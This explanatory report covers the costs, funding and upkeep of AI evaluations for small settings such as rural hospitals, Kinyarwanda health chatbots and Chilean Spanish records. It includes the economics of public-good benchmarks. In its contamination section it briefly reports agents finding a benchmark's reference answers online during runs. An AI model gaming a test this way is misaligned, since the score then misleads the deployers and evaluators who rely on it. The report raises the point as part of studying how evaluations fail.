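# Who Pays for and Maintains AI Evaluations for Small Deployment Contexts

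## What an evaluation for a small context is, and what kind of good it is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves on defined tasks, with a stated scoring method. The best-known evaluations measure general abilities, such as answering exam questions or writing software. A hospital, school district or ministry that wants to use a system needs to know whether it works on its own patients or pupils, in its own language, with its own forms. Local evaluation means testing a system on data or tasks from the place where people will use it. The cost of such a test depends little on how many people the place serves, so the cost per person is high in a small place. It is often unclear who should pay for the test or keep it up to date.

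Sepsis prediction in US hospitals shows what can go wrong without a local evaluation. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising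 alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

Most retellings oversimplify why the number fell. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of a model being used on a different population from the one its makers tested it on. Singh, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, emphasises how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

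Differences between hospitals also matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of the model and got 0.65. One of the studies it drew on covered nine hospitals, where the model's score ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

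Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four large health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records. Yet the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended, and no published average would have revealed the problem. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

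### The parties, and three small contexts

In this case, Epic is the developer, an organisation that builds or sells an AI model or a product based on one. The hospitals are deployers, organisations that put a system to use. A third-party evaluator tests systems that it neither builds nor deploys. A benchmark is a reusable evaluation made of fixed test items, reference answers and a scoring method, so that anyone who has it can compare systems. Michigan, a deployer, evaluated a product on its own wards but did not produce a benchmark, because its patient records cannot be passed on for others to reuse.

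A small deployment context is a setting with its own language, population, rules or workflow, but too few users or too little revenue to attract spending on evaluations by itself.

A small rural hospital is the clearest example of a small deployment context. In the United States, a "critical access hospital" has at most 25 acute care beds and, with some exceptions, is more than 35 miles from the next hospital. There were 1,388 of them in July 2026, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Critical Access Hospitals (CAHs)*. Central Montana Medical Center, for example, has 25 beds, serves about 7,000 residents and uses AI to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation (American Hospital Association, 2026).

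Such a hospital has too few patients to evaluate a model quickly, even if it can afford to. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, concluded that testing a prediction model on new patients takes at least 100 cases of the predicted event, and ideally 200 or more. In the 2021 Michigan study, about 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. At that rate, 100 cases take some 1,400 hospitalisations. A hospital that admits ten patients a week would need almost three years to collect them, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model.

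A maternal-health chatbot in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, would serve a context that is "small" because there is little money in it, even though about 60,000 community health workers might use such a tool. Kinyarwanda is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text, speech or test data for building and testing AI. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) comes closest to a test for this chatbot. In it, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 of these workers to record the clinical questions that come up in their rounds, and ended with 5,609 usable questions, 802 of them about mothers and newborns.

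The last example is document extraction in Chilean Spanish, such as software that reads a clinic's free-text notes and fills in structured fields. This case is easy to overlook because Spanish is not a low-resource language. But Chilean usage differs from Colombian, and what counts as a correct answer differs between a medical record and a court filing. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, therefore label each test by task, domain and regional variety, so this one would be "extraction, medical, Chilean Spanish". They run LatamBoard, the Latin American benchmark hub they propose as the remedy, so they have a stake in the claim that such benchmarks are missing.

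### Why a general test does not replace a local one

The obvious shortcut is to translate an existing test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what this loses in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They ran 30 language models on widely used benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In Chinese, CMMLU, a localised benchmark made of questions from real Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for a machine translation of the English exam benchmark MMLU and 0.49 for GlobalMMLU, which was translated by people.

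Advocates of local testing like to quote these figures, but the evidence behind them is limited. Wu and colleagues tested five languages but had a localised benchmark only for Chinese, so the comparison rests on one benchmark in one very well-resourced language. Thirty models is also a small sample, and by the usual approximation the 95% interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.41 to 0.84. The gap between the two figures is probably somewhat more certain than that, because both come from the same models. Two other translated benchmarks, ARC for science (0.82) and MGSM for mathematics (0.86), did better in Chinese than the local exam. Reasoning problems seem to translate better than questions that depend on local knowledge.

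The finding is also limited because votes on Chatbot Arena record which answer visitors prefer, often on writing tasks, and a preferred answer is not necessarily safe advice for a pregnant woman in a Rwandan village. The finding is a fair warning against relying on a translated general-knowledge exam alone, but it is weak evidence about Kinyarwanda or a clinic in Chile.

In the Rwandan study, local experts scored the answers of five models out of 5, on criteria that included understanding of the local context. Meditron, an open medical model, averaged a respectable 3.99 in English but produced unusable output in Kinyarwanda. The other four scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English. The English scores were therefore a decent guide for four of the five models, but only a test in Kinyarwanda could show which one was the exception. Newer models have since replaced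 all five, which is a reason to run the questions again rather than treat the old scores as evidence that current models do well or badly in Kinyarwanda.

Borrowing the relevant part of a general benchmark helps somewhat. Dey, Manvi S and colleagues (2025) wanted to test a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for an underserved community in India, so they took 637 queries on the subject from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations. These queries matched the chatbot's topic but not its local setting, and they observe that evaluation for such uses still relies heavily on benchmarks designed around Western norms.

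Benchmarks cannot answer every question about an AI system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates benchmarking, which measures a system's output on fixed datasets, from wider testing that can take place where people work. A benchmark can measure how accurately a system summarises text, but a Montana hospital has to find out on the ward whether the summaries save a nurse any time.

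General tests are still useful as a cheap first filter, because a model that fails them badly is unlikely to do well in a rural clinic. But they leave open the questions a deployer most needs to settle, such as where to set the alert threshold.

### What an evaluation is made of

Evaluation infrastructure is everything that lets people run an evaluation repeatedly: test items, scoring code, computing, hosting, trained reviewers and maintainers. Daniel and colleagues describe the fixed part as an exam, consisting of a task definition, inputs, reference answers and a scoring function. The AI system, which can be a single model or a workflow containing several, changes from run to run.

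Writing an evaluation takes four kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. Someone from the field has to know what a correct answer is, a machine-learning engineer has to turn that judgment into a scoring function, a statistician has to make the sample representative, and a software developer has to make the evaluation run reliably. Daniel and colleagues think the limiting factor is a shortage of field experts who can meet the other three requirements. Besides its 101 health workers, the Rwandan project needed six nurses to screen the questions, eight linguists and two supervisors to check transcripts and translations, doctors and senior nurses to write comparison answers, expert evaluators to score everything, and a custom phone app to collect the recordings. Most of this cost is fixed, meaning it does not depend on how many people use the result.

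A shared evaluation also needs a maintainer, the person or organisation responsible for correcting, updating and rerunning it. The record of existing benchmarks gives little support to Daniel and colleagues' promise of benchmarks "built once, measured forever". Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that a popular benchmark stays hard enough to tell models apart for only 2.6 years on average, and note that even MMLU contains numerous errors. Reference answers can also become wrong when clinical guidelines change. Daniel and colleagues concede that nobody has settled who maintains the tests or who pays for the computing.

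### Public goods, club goods and tests that wear out

Who might pay for an evaluation depends partly on who can benefit without paying. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers out. A private good, such as a sandwich, is both. A public good is neither, so people who don't contribute are hard to keep out. A club good is excludable but not rival, so members can share it without using it up. Evaluations fall into several of these categories.

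| Object | Does one use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark | No | No | Public good |
| Test shared within a consortium | No | Yes | Club good |
| A hospital's own validation report | No, but outsiders can apply little of it | Yes, until it publishes | Private in practice, with spillovers |
| Public test that developers train on | Partly | No | Public good that wears out |

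If an open benchmark for Chilean medical records is put online, a ministry in Santiago and a start-up in Berlin can both download it without limiting each other's use. Each still pays for its own computing, but neither has to pay for writing the benchmark, which is the expensive part. That invites free riding, which means benefiting from something that others pay for without contributing. The section on developers' incentives explains why this leaves such tests short of money.

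Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar institutions pool validation data when one alone has too few cases. Ten rural hospitals with a dozen sepsis cases a year each would together pass the 100-case minimum within a year. They could restrict the results to members who had contributed records or money, which would make the evaluation a club good. Pooling doesn't require hospitals to share patient records. In the study of Epic's second version, the four health systems each ran the analysis on their own data and combined only the results. They then published the combined results, which made them a public good.

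A single hospital's validation report is harder to place in the grid. It is as easy to copy as a benchmark, but it behaves like a private good because its value drops quickly outside that hospital. Michigan's cut-off of 14, for example, is of no direct use to Emory. The report can still have spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not pay for it. When Michigan published its 2021 result, hundreds of other hospitals learned for free that they had reason to check the same product.

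Public tests are the exception when they can wear out. Running a model on a benchmark does no harm, but training a model on its items contaminates it. The model's score is then misleadingly high, and the test becomes less informative for the next user. Schwartz and colleagues list contamination among the standing weaknesses of benchmarks, along with tuning models to do well on leaderboards. Wu and colleagues cite research in which contamination carried over from one language to another, so a translated test may be contaminated from the start. A developer who trains on the items depletes a resource that everyone else was relying on, much as one boat can overfish a shared lake.

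This is awkward for the LatamBoard plan, in which public institutions use a single open benchmark as an audit and companies use it as a target for improving their products. A company that has tuned its system on the items the auditor uses will score well whether or not the system handles new documents well. The standard defence is a held-out test set, whose items are kept private so that models cannot be trained on them. It works only if someone trustworthy holds the items and runs the tests for everyone else, and then the benchmark is no longer fully open. Daniel and colleagues present the double use as efficient because the benchmark only has to be written once, but they leave contamination, the leaking of test items into training, as an open question.

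Several groups already contribute money or labour to this work. Developers test their own products and sometimes publish benchmarks, as OpenAI did with HealthBench. Deployers pay to check systems on their own records, either alone or through consortium fees, and can also hire commercial or independent evaluators. Governments pay through research grants, among other routes. For example, the US National Science Foundation supported *MATRI* (2026), a project to build and evaluate a multilingual maternal-health assistant. Philanthropy is prominent in low-resource languages. The Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub are backing the 26 African-language projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, including a Kinyarwanda AI tutor for community health workers. Volunteers also contribute labour. The 101 Rwandan health workers who supplied the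 clinical questions received a smartphone and their travel costs, but no pay for their time.

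## What it costs to build, run and maintain an evaluation

How much an evaluation costs depends on how long people go on using it. Over T years,

**total cost = build cost + T × (reruns per year × cost per run + yearly upkeep)**

Building an evaluation means paying the field experts, engineers and statistician who create the test. A run puts one AI system through the whole test once. It costs what the system's developer charges for the answers, plus the grading, which for open-ended answers has usually meant paying people to read them. Maintenance costs cover the maintainer's time, hosting, and new items to replace those that have leaked into training data or gone out of date.

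Published figures usually cover just one of these terms, which makes them easy to misread.

### Writing the items

The broadest estimate comes from Wu and colleagues, who put the cost of the multilingual benchmarks in 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 at more than $11 million. They based this on the approximate size of each dataset and an assumed average cost of $0.10 per example, not on actual budgets. The total implies about 110 million examples, or roughly 54,000 per paper.

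At $30 an hour, ten cents pays for twelve seconds of work, which may be enough to label a headline as good or bad news. News was the most common source of text in these benchmarks, at 17%, while health made up only 4.5%. A clinical question takes far longer because someone has to think of a realistic case, write an answer that other clinicians would accept, and have a colleague check it.

Even checking machine translations is slow. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, started with 1,000 English questions and machine translations of them into eight other languages. Two medical experts reviewed every translation, for a total of 16,000 reviews. Split evenly among the project's 23 physicians and other medical experts, that would have been about 700 reviews each. The project took two years.

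Experts also charge more for harder work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) examines the pay of more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals on micro1, a platform that hires them to train and evaluate AI. On average they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of a useful test question rises ever faster as models improve, because only questions near the limit of what models can do still distinguish the best models from each other.

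That account is plausible for tests of the most advanced models, but it applies less to a local test. A chatbot for Rwandan health workers needs a test made of ordinary questions with correct answers. The difficulty is finding people who know both the medicine and the language. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) describes this shortage as the main limit on testing in African languages.

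Language expertise adds to the cost of evaluating speech recognition. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) paid bilingual native speakers $10 to $50 an hour to transcribe 61 hours of African conversation in which people switch between languages mid-sentence. After a first review, a second annotator independently checked the transcripts. Linguists then wrote separate scoring rules for each of the 12 languages tested, and native speakers checked those too. Separate rules are needed because a generic scoring program can give credit for the wrong word. In Yoruba, for example, *igba* without its tone marks could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg".

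The statistician's main job is to work out how many items the evaluation needs. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 250 questions, it is about 5 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so precision is expensive when each item costs $25 rather than ten cents.

### Running the models

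Querying a model is cheap for a question-and-answer test. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from September 2025. At those prices, a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $10 from GPT-5 and $75 from Claude Opus 4.1.

Agents cost much more to evaluate. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by browsing websites or running code. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks and spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts, or $1.84 per attempt. Testing a model cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, which tests web browsing. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

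The $40,000 paid for computing, not staff. It also paid for only one run of each combination of model and surrounding software, as Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, so the results give little evidence of how much a score varies between runs. He calculates that testing one more agent on the benchmarks he studied from the leaderboard costs a median of about $800.

Smaller projects face similar extra costs. *PBT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents check software for bugs, spent $2,288 on 4,800 attempts by eight models. Further tests after peer review added about $1,750. Neither figure includes the pilot runs or a discarded version of the test.

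Published costs can be much too high because some cost trackers miss the discount developers give when a model rereads text it has recently processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a run with a published cost of $489.29 that works out at $41.76 once the discount is counted properly.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the overall cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For software engineering, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no fall in that price. Over the same period, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

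A hospital can therefore expect reruns to get cheaper if it is content with last year's level of performance, but it can't count on savings if it wants to test each new top model.

### Leaks, ageing and broken software

A test loses value even if nobody changes it. Esposito and Zhang describe this as depreciation, where next year's validity equals this year's, minus what wears out, plus what new work restores. If a test loses a fifth of its remaining value each year and nobody restores it, about a third is left after five years.

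The rate at which benchmarks saturate is uncertain. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that their five best models scored too close together to tell apart. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five, but the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate less than others of similar age.

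Saturation is a smaller problem for a deployer than for a developer. If every leading model passes a sound test of maternal-health advice, a ministry can choose the cheapest one. The ministry still needs to add new test items when clinical guidelines change or existing items leak.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with only one. The categories are hard to apply, since two outside coders who used them on published documents often disagreed. The paper also notes that some contamination happens during a run, so nobody can certify a test as clean when it is released. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one benchmark in which an agent had located the reference answer online. Finding such cases means going through the logs, which adds work to every run.

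Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks either. Only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, though, so this is weak evidence against keeping items secret.

Software also breaks. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several of the agents that Kapoor and colleagues were testing stopped working. The researchers also found that some providers change the model behind a service without notice, so two runs under the same name may test different systems. After paying for one agent's runs, they discovered that its instructions contained actual test examples, and they had to throw those results away. A maintainer has to deal with problems like these even in a year when no item needs replacing.

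### A worked budget

The amounts in this example budget are assumptions rather than averages from real projects. A team writes 1,000 open-ended clinical questions. Each question takes 50 minutes of clinician time at $30 an hour, so it costs $25 and the full set costs $25,000. Engineering adds $10,000.

Each year the team replaces 20% of the items for $5,000 and pays a part-time maintainer $6,000, enough for about four hours a week at the same rate. It also tests ten models and pays people $15,000 to grade the 10,000 answers, at three minutes each. The fees for model queries and hosting are small enough to leave out.

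The formula gives a five-year cost of $35,000 + 5 × (10 × $1,500 + $11,000) = $165,000. The team spends $130,000 of this, or 79%, after building the test, so a grant that covers only the build would pay for about a fifth of the total.

| Assumption changed | Build | Each year | Five-year total | Share after the build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35,000 | $26,000 | $165,000 | 79% |
| Clinicians cost $100 an hour | $93,300 | $72,700 | $456,700 | 80% |
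| Each item takes 100 minutes | $60,000 | $31,000 | $215,000 | 72% |
| The team replaces 40% of items a year | $35,000 | $31,000 | $190,000 | 82% |
| Two people grade every answer | $35,000 | $41,000 | $240,000 | 85% |
| The team tests three models a year | $35,000 | $15,500 | $112,500 | 69% |
| Multiple choice, scored by software | $35,000 | $11,000 | $90,000 | 61% |

The total cost depends heavily on pay, but the share spent after the build does not, because clinicians do most of the work in both phases. Doubling the replacement rate adds only $25,000 over five years.

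Grading is by far the largest cost. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest way to avoid it, but they don't test how a chatbot answers open questions, such as a pregnant woman's question about bleeding. Testing fewer models is often a better way to save money. A small deployer rarely has ten serious candidates, and cutting the number from ten to three saves $52,500.

### Shared software and items written by models

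Shared software can reduce the engineering time an evaluation takes. Setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, and they report that it now takes hours. Building that software was itself a substantial engineering project, so evaluators save this time only if someone else has paid for the software.

The cost of writing items could fall further if a language model drafted or translated each question and a clinician spent 10 minutes checking it instead of 50 minutes writing it. In the worked example, the initial items would then cost $5,000 rather than $25,000, the yearly replacements would cost $1,000, and the five-year total would drop to $125,000. Whether the items would still be good enough depends on the language.

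In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), medical experts rated the accuracy of machine-translated test questions out of 5, giving French 4.93, Swahili 4.41 and Yoruba 3.74. The two Yoruba experts agreed on whether a translation was poor, middling or good only 53% of the time, so a team working in Yoruba would have to budget for a third reviewer to settle disagreements.

Small translation errors can also have large effects on scores. The HealMed experts changed only 1.8% of the words in the Swahili translations and 1.1% in the Zulu ones, but when 14 models were tested on the original and corrected translations, their scores moved by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Some of this is probably noise, because the average ignores the direction of each change, so random rises and falls don't cancel out. But the changes were larger than in any of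 the better-resourced languages, and larger than the 2.5-point margin of error for a test with 1,000 items. Paying for 1,000 questions to get a precise score makes little sense if errors in an unchecked translation undo that precision.

Test questions are not always better in languages with more text. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of medical models, reports ratings of how well sample questions kept their medical content and purpose across languages. The ratings averaged 4.90 out of 5 in English, 3.41 in Swahili and 3.45 in Somali. French has far more text than Hausa but averaged 3.47, compared with 4.03 for Hausa. With only 25 samples in each language other than English, differences between the raters may explain much of the variation.

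Synthetic speech could also cut costs. A computer can splice or generate sentences that mix two languages, so nobody has to find and transcribe real conversations. Ashungafac and colleagues object that such recordings reproduce neither the background noise nor the way bilingual people really talk. They make a good case, but they did not test the same systems on both kinds of speech, so they could not measure how much synthetic speech would skew the results. The natural recordings were hard, and even the best of the five systems they tested got about 36% of words wrong on average.

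### AI graders

Grading is the biggest yearly cost, so using a language model for it could save the most money. An AI grader is a model that scores another model's answers. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". If an AI grader scored every answer and people rechecked a tenth of them, grading in the worked example would fall from $15,000 a year to about $1,500 plus small fees. The five-year total would drop from $165,000 to roughly $97,500.

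AI grading only works if the grader agrees with people competent in the language of the test, and few researchers have checked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026) reports that a search of the main archive of language-technology papers found 650 on AI grading, only 33 of which used it in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of those 33 used a single grader, and many relied on it more than the evidence justified.

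AI graders have shown encouraging results on narrow questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared an AI grader with trained annotators on 3,864 marking criteria in English and Chinese and found 95.4% agreement. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between an AI grader and a native Swahili speaker on whether an English and a Swahili answer meant the same. In one disagreement, the grader treated "they're still learning" as equivalent to a Swahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness", which the human annotator found much harsher.

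In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), each pair of the three AI graders agreed on at least 97.5% of short answers in Swahili, a higher rate than in English. This consistency is reassuring, but the graders may still share mistakes, and the figure does not compare them with people.

Longer answers are harder. The HealMed team had an AI grader and medical experts score the same open-ended answers on a five-point scale. The two were within one point of each other for 95.6% of answers in Thai, 88.9% in Chinese and 64.4% in Japanese. So the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to how well a grader will do in it, since Japanese has far more than Thai. In Japanese the grader was also 0.76 points harsher on average. Adding 0.76 to every score would not have fixed this, because its scores barely rose and fell with the experts' scores. (The experts rated most Japanese answers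 highly, which left little variation to follow.)

The team used the same grader for Swahili and Zulu, where the team reported the steepest falls in quality, but had no expert scores to check it against because recruiting enough clinicians had proved too difficult. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language lessons in ten African languages, native speakers mostly gave higher scores than the AI grader, and the gap was wider in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. An uncorrected AI grader might therefore lead a school to reject a tutor that its own teachers would accept.

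Using both machine translation and AI grading to save money may also make a test less reliable. The HealMed team's AI grader gave higher scores when the questions were raw machine translations than when experts had corrected them, in 18 of the 24 combinations of language and dataset. The differences were small, around a tenth of a point. The team suspects that the grader handles literal, translated wording more easily. If so, using the two methods together would hide some of the test's errors.

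Some of the evidence against AI graders comes from older models. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistently a grader scored the same content across languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best results, 0.54 on one task and 0.32 on another, came from GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. But *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026) still concludes that a team must validate both the grader and its instructions separately in each language.

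Human graders can also disagree. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two raters independently scored answers to medical questions in Hausa. They agreed well on whether an answer was correct, at 0.70 on a similar scale, but poorly on whether it was harmful, at 0.22. In nearly all of the 22 disagreements over harm, one rater called a garbled reply to an emergency harmful because the patient would get no help, while the other did not because it contained no bad advice. The scoring guide allowed both readings. A better guide would have taken an expert a few hours to write. Replacing the human graders with a model without improving the guide would leave the ambiguity in place and make it harder to see.

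Properly checking an automated grader against human graders is affordable. The HealMed comparison used 45 answers per language, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around the Japanese figure. If true agreement is near 90%, estimating it to within 3 points takes about 400 answers. At three minutes per answer and $30 an hour, that costs roughly $600 per language, and the team has to repeat the check whenever it changes the grader. Full human grading costs $15,000 a year, so the check is worth paying for, provided the team goes back to human graders if the grader fails.

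### Fewer items

The other way to cut the cost of a run is to ask fewer questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, helps to choose which ones to keep. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

so a model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. How much an answer reveals about ability is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.05 when p is 95%. In other words, a question that nearly every model gets right tells you little about which model is better.

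Ndzomga applied this idea to agents by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved. That removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and still ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. Across his tests, the best selection methods kept a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full benchmark, and even in the hardest case about 90% of pairs of agents were in the correct order. The shortened tests were much worse at predicting the actual scores. The share of variation they explained fell from 90% under easy conditions to 54% in the worst case. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. One benchmark had only four, so he left it out of the main results.

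A leaderboard only needs to rank models, but a clinic needs to know how often a model gives dangerous advice, and it can't learn that from a method that preserves ranks but not scores. The method would also tend to drop the questions a clinic cares about most. If 98% of models recognise the warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, that question is nearly worthless under item response theory, yet the clinic would badly want to know if its chosen model was among the other 2%. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed set of safety questions, whatever their difficulty, and shorten the rest of the test.

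Halving the questions in each rerun would save $37,500 in the worked example. It would not reduce the cost of the build, because a team has to write all the questions and try them on several models before it knows which are informative. Marivate makes the same point about human judgments in the least-resourced languages, where the initial pool of annotations the method needs often doesn't exist.

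*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes a different shortcut for evaluating agents: stopping an attempt once its outcome is predictable. That could save money on software benchmarks, where one pass with a leading model can cost several hundred dollars, but it saves little on a question-and-answer test with $10 in query fees.

None of these methods replaces the maintainer. If model-drafted items and AI grading both worked as hoped, the five-year total in the worked example would fall from $165,000 to $57,500, and the maintainer's $30,000 would be more than half of that.

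## Why developers spend little on testing small contexts

A developer has a commercial reason to fund a local evaluation if it expects the extra profit from that context to exceed the cost. Society gains from the evaluation if the total benefit to all its users exceeds the cost. A test can easily be worth its cost to society but not to the developer, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer for it.

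The economist Paul Samuelson gave the second condition its mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Because many people can use a public good at once, the rule adds up what it is worth to each of them:

**build the test if b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C**

Here b is the benefit to each user and C is the cost. Samuelson's own condition says society should keep adding to a public good until everyone's combined benefit from a little more equals the cost of providing it. The version above applies to the choice of whether to build a test at all.

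### Forty deployers and a $165,000 test

The test of 1,000 clinical questions in the worked budget costs $165,000 over five years. Suppose 40 deployers would each gain $6,000 from it in that time, for example by avoiding a bad purchase. The total benefit would be $240,000, so building the test would leave society $75,000 better off. But no deployer will pay $165,000 for a test that is worth $6,000 to it.

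A developer is in a better position but would still lose money on the test. If the test brought in four more customers, each worth $5,000 in profit over the five years, the developer would earn $20,000. It only needs to test its own model rather than ten, which lowers the cost to $97,500, almost five times what it would earn. If a language model also drafted the questions and graded most of the answers, the cost would fall to about $51,000, still more than the developer would earn.

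The developer earns so little of the $240,000 partly because deployers keep most of the benefit. The test may also show that a rival's model is better, and if the test is open, rivals can use it to improve their own products. Esposito and Zhang use α for the share of a benchmark's social value, V, that its producer can turn into income. The producer pays for the benchmark only if αV > C, where C is its cost. In this example α is about 8%, and it would have to be at least 69% to cover the full $165,000.

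In Esposito and Zhang's model, the producer also decides how much to spend, so a low α can lead to poor tests as well as missing ones. A producer might recruit fewer experts or skip contamination checks. Esposito and Zhang assume α is below 1 without estimating it, so the model predicts a shortfall but not its size.

If all 40 deployers shared the cost equally, each would pay $4,125 and come out $1,875 ahead. But 28 deployers could cover the cost by paying almost their full $6,000 each, so as many as 12 could refuse to pay and still get the test, and each deployer has reason to hope it will be one of them.

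Asking deployers what the test is worth to them doesn't solve this. Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson's main worry was that people can hide how much they value a public good, hoping others will pay. If the fee depended on the answer and all 40 deployers said $2,000, the apparent benefit would be $80,000 and nobody would build the test. If they expected someone else to pay, they would have reason to exaggerate instead, and 40 claims of $10,000 would seem to justify a test costing almost $400,000.

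Samuelson concluded that neither markets nor voluntary contributions would reach the best outcome, and Hammond notes that Samuelson had no workable alternative. But Samuelson conceded that most of what governments provide lies between a pure public good and a pure private one. Some evaluations also fall between the two, such as a held-out test whose owner runs it only for those who pay.

### Customers who would buy anyway

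Even a developer that invests in quality may neglect some of its customers. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist sets quality according to what it is worth to marginal customers, the ones who are close to not buying. Gaudin (2022), in *Quality and Imperfect Competition*, explains that the monopolist disregards how much quality matters to its other customers.

Suppose a company sells 100 subscriptions at $100 each, and serving a customer costs it almost nothing. An improvement would be worth $10 to each of 90 customers and $2 to each of the other 10, who are barely willing to pay the current price. If the company makes the improvement, it can raise its price by $2 without losing anyone, which brings in another $200. If it raises the price by $10, it loses those 10 customers and its revenue falls from $10,000 to $9,900. So if the improvement costs $500, the company won't make it,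 even though it is worth $920 to the customers in total.

The same logic can also lead a company to provide too much quality. If the 10 marginal customers valued the improvement at $10 each and the other 90 at $2 each, the company might raise its price by $10 and earn up to $1,000 from an improvement worth only $280 to its customers.

Whether a small deployer loses out therefore depends on whether it has alternatives. A rural hospital that keeps its records in a vendor's system is unlikely to leave over one weak alert, so the vendor loses little by not checking how the alert performs there. A ministry still deciding whether to adopt a chatbot is a marginal customer, so the developer has more reason to satisfy it.

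Competition doesn't necessarily help. Gaudin extends the analysis to several firms and finds that they can supply too little quality even when all customers value it equally. This happens when price cuts attract rivals' customers more effectively than quality improvements do. That seems likely when a ministry can quickly compare two chatbots' prices but has no easy way to compare their advice in Kinyarwanda.

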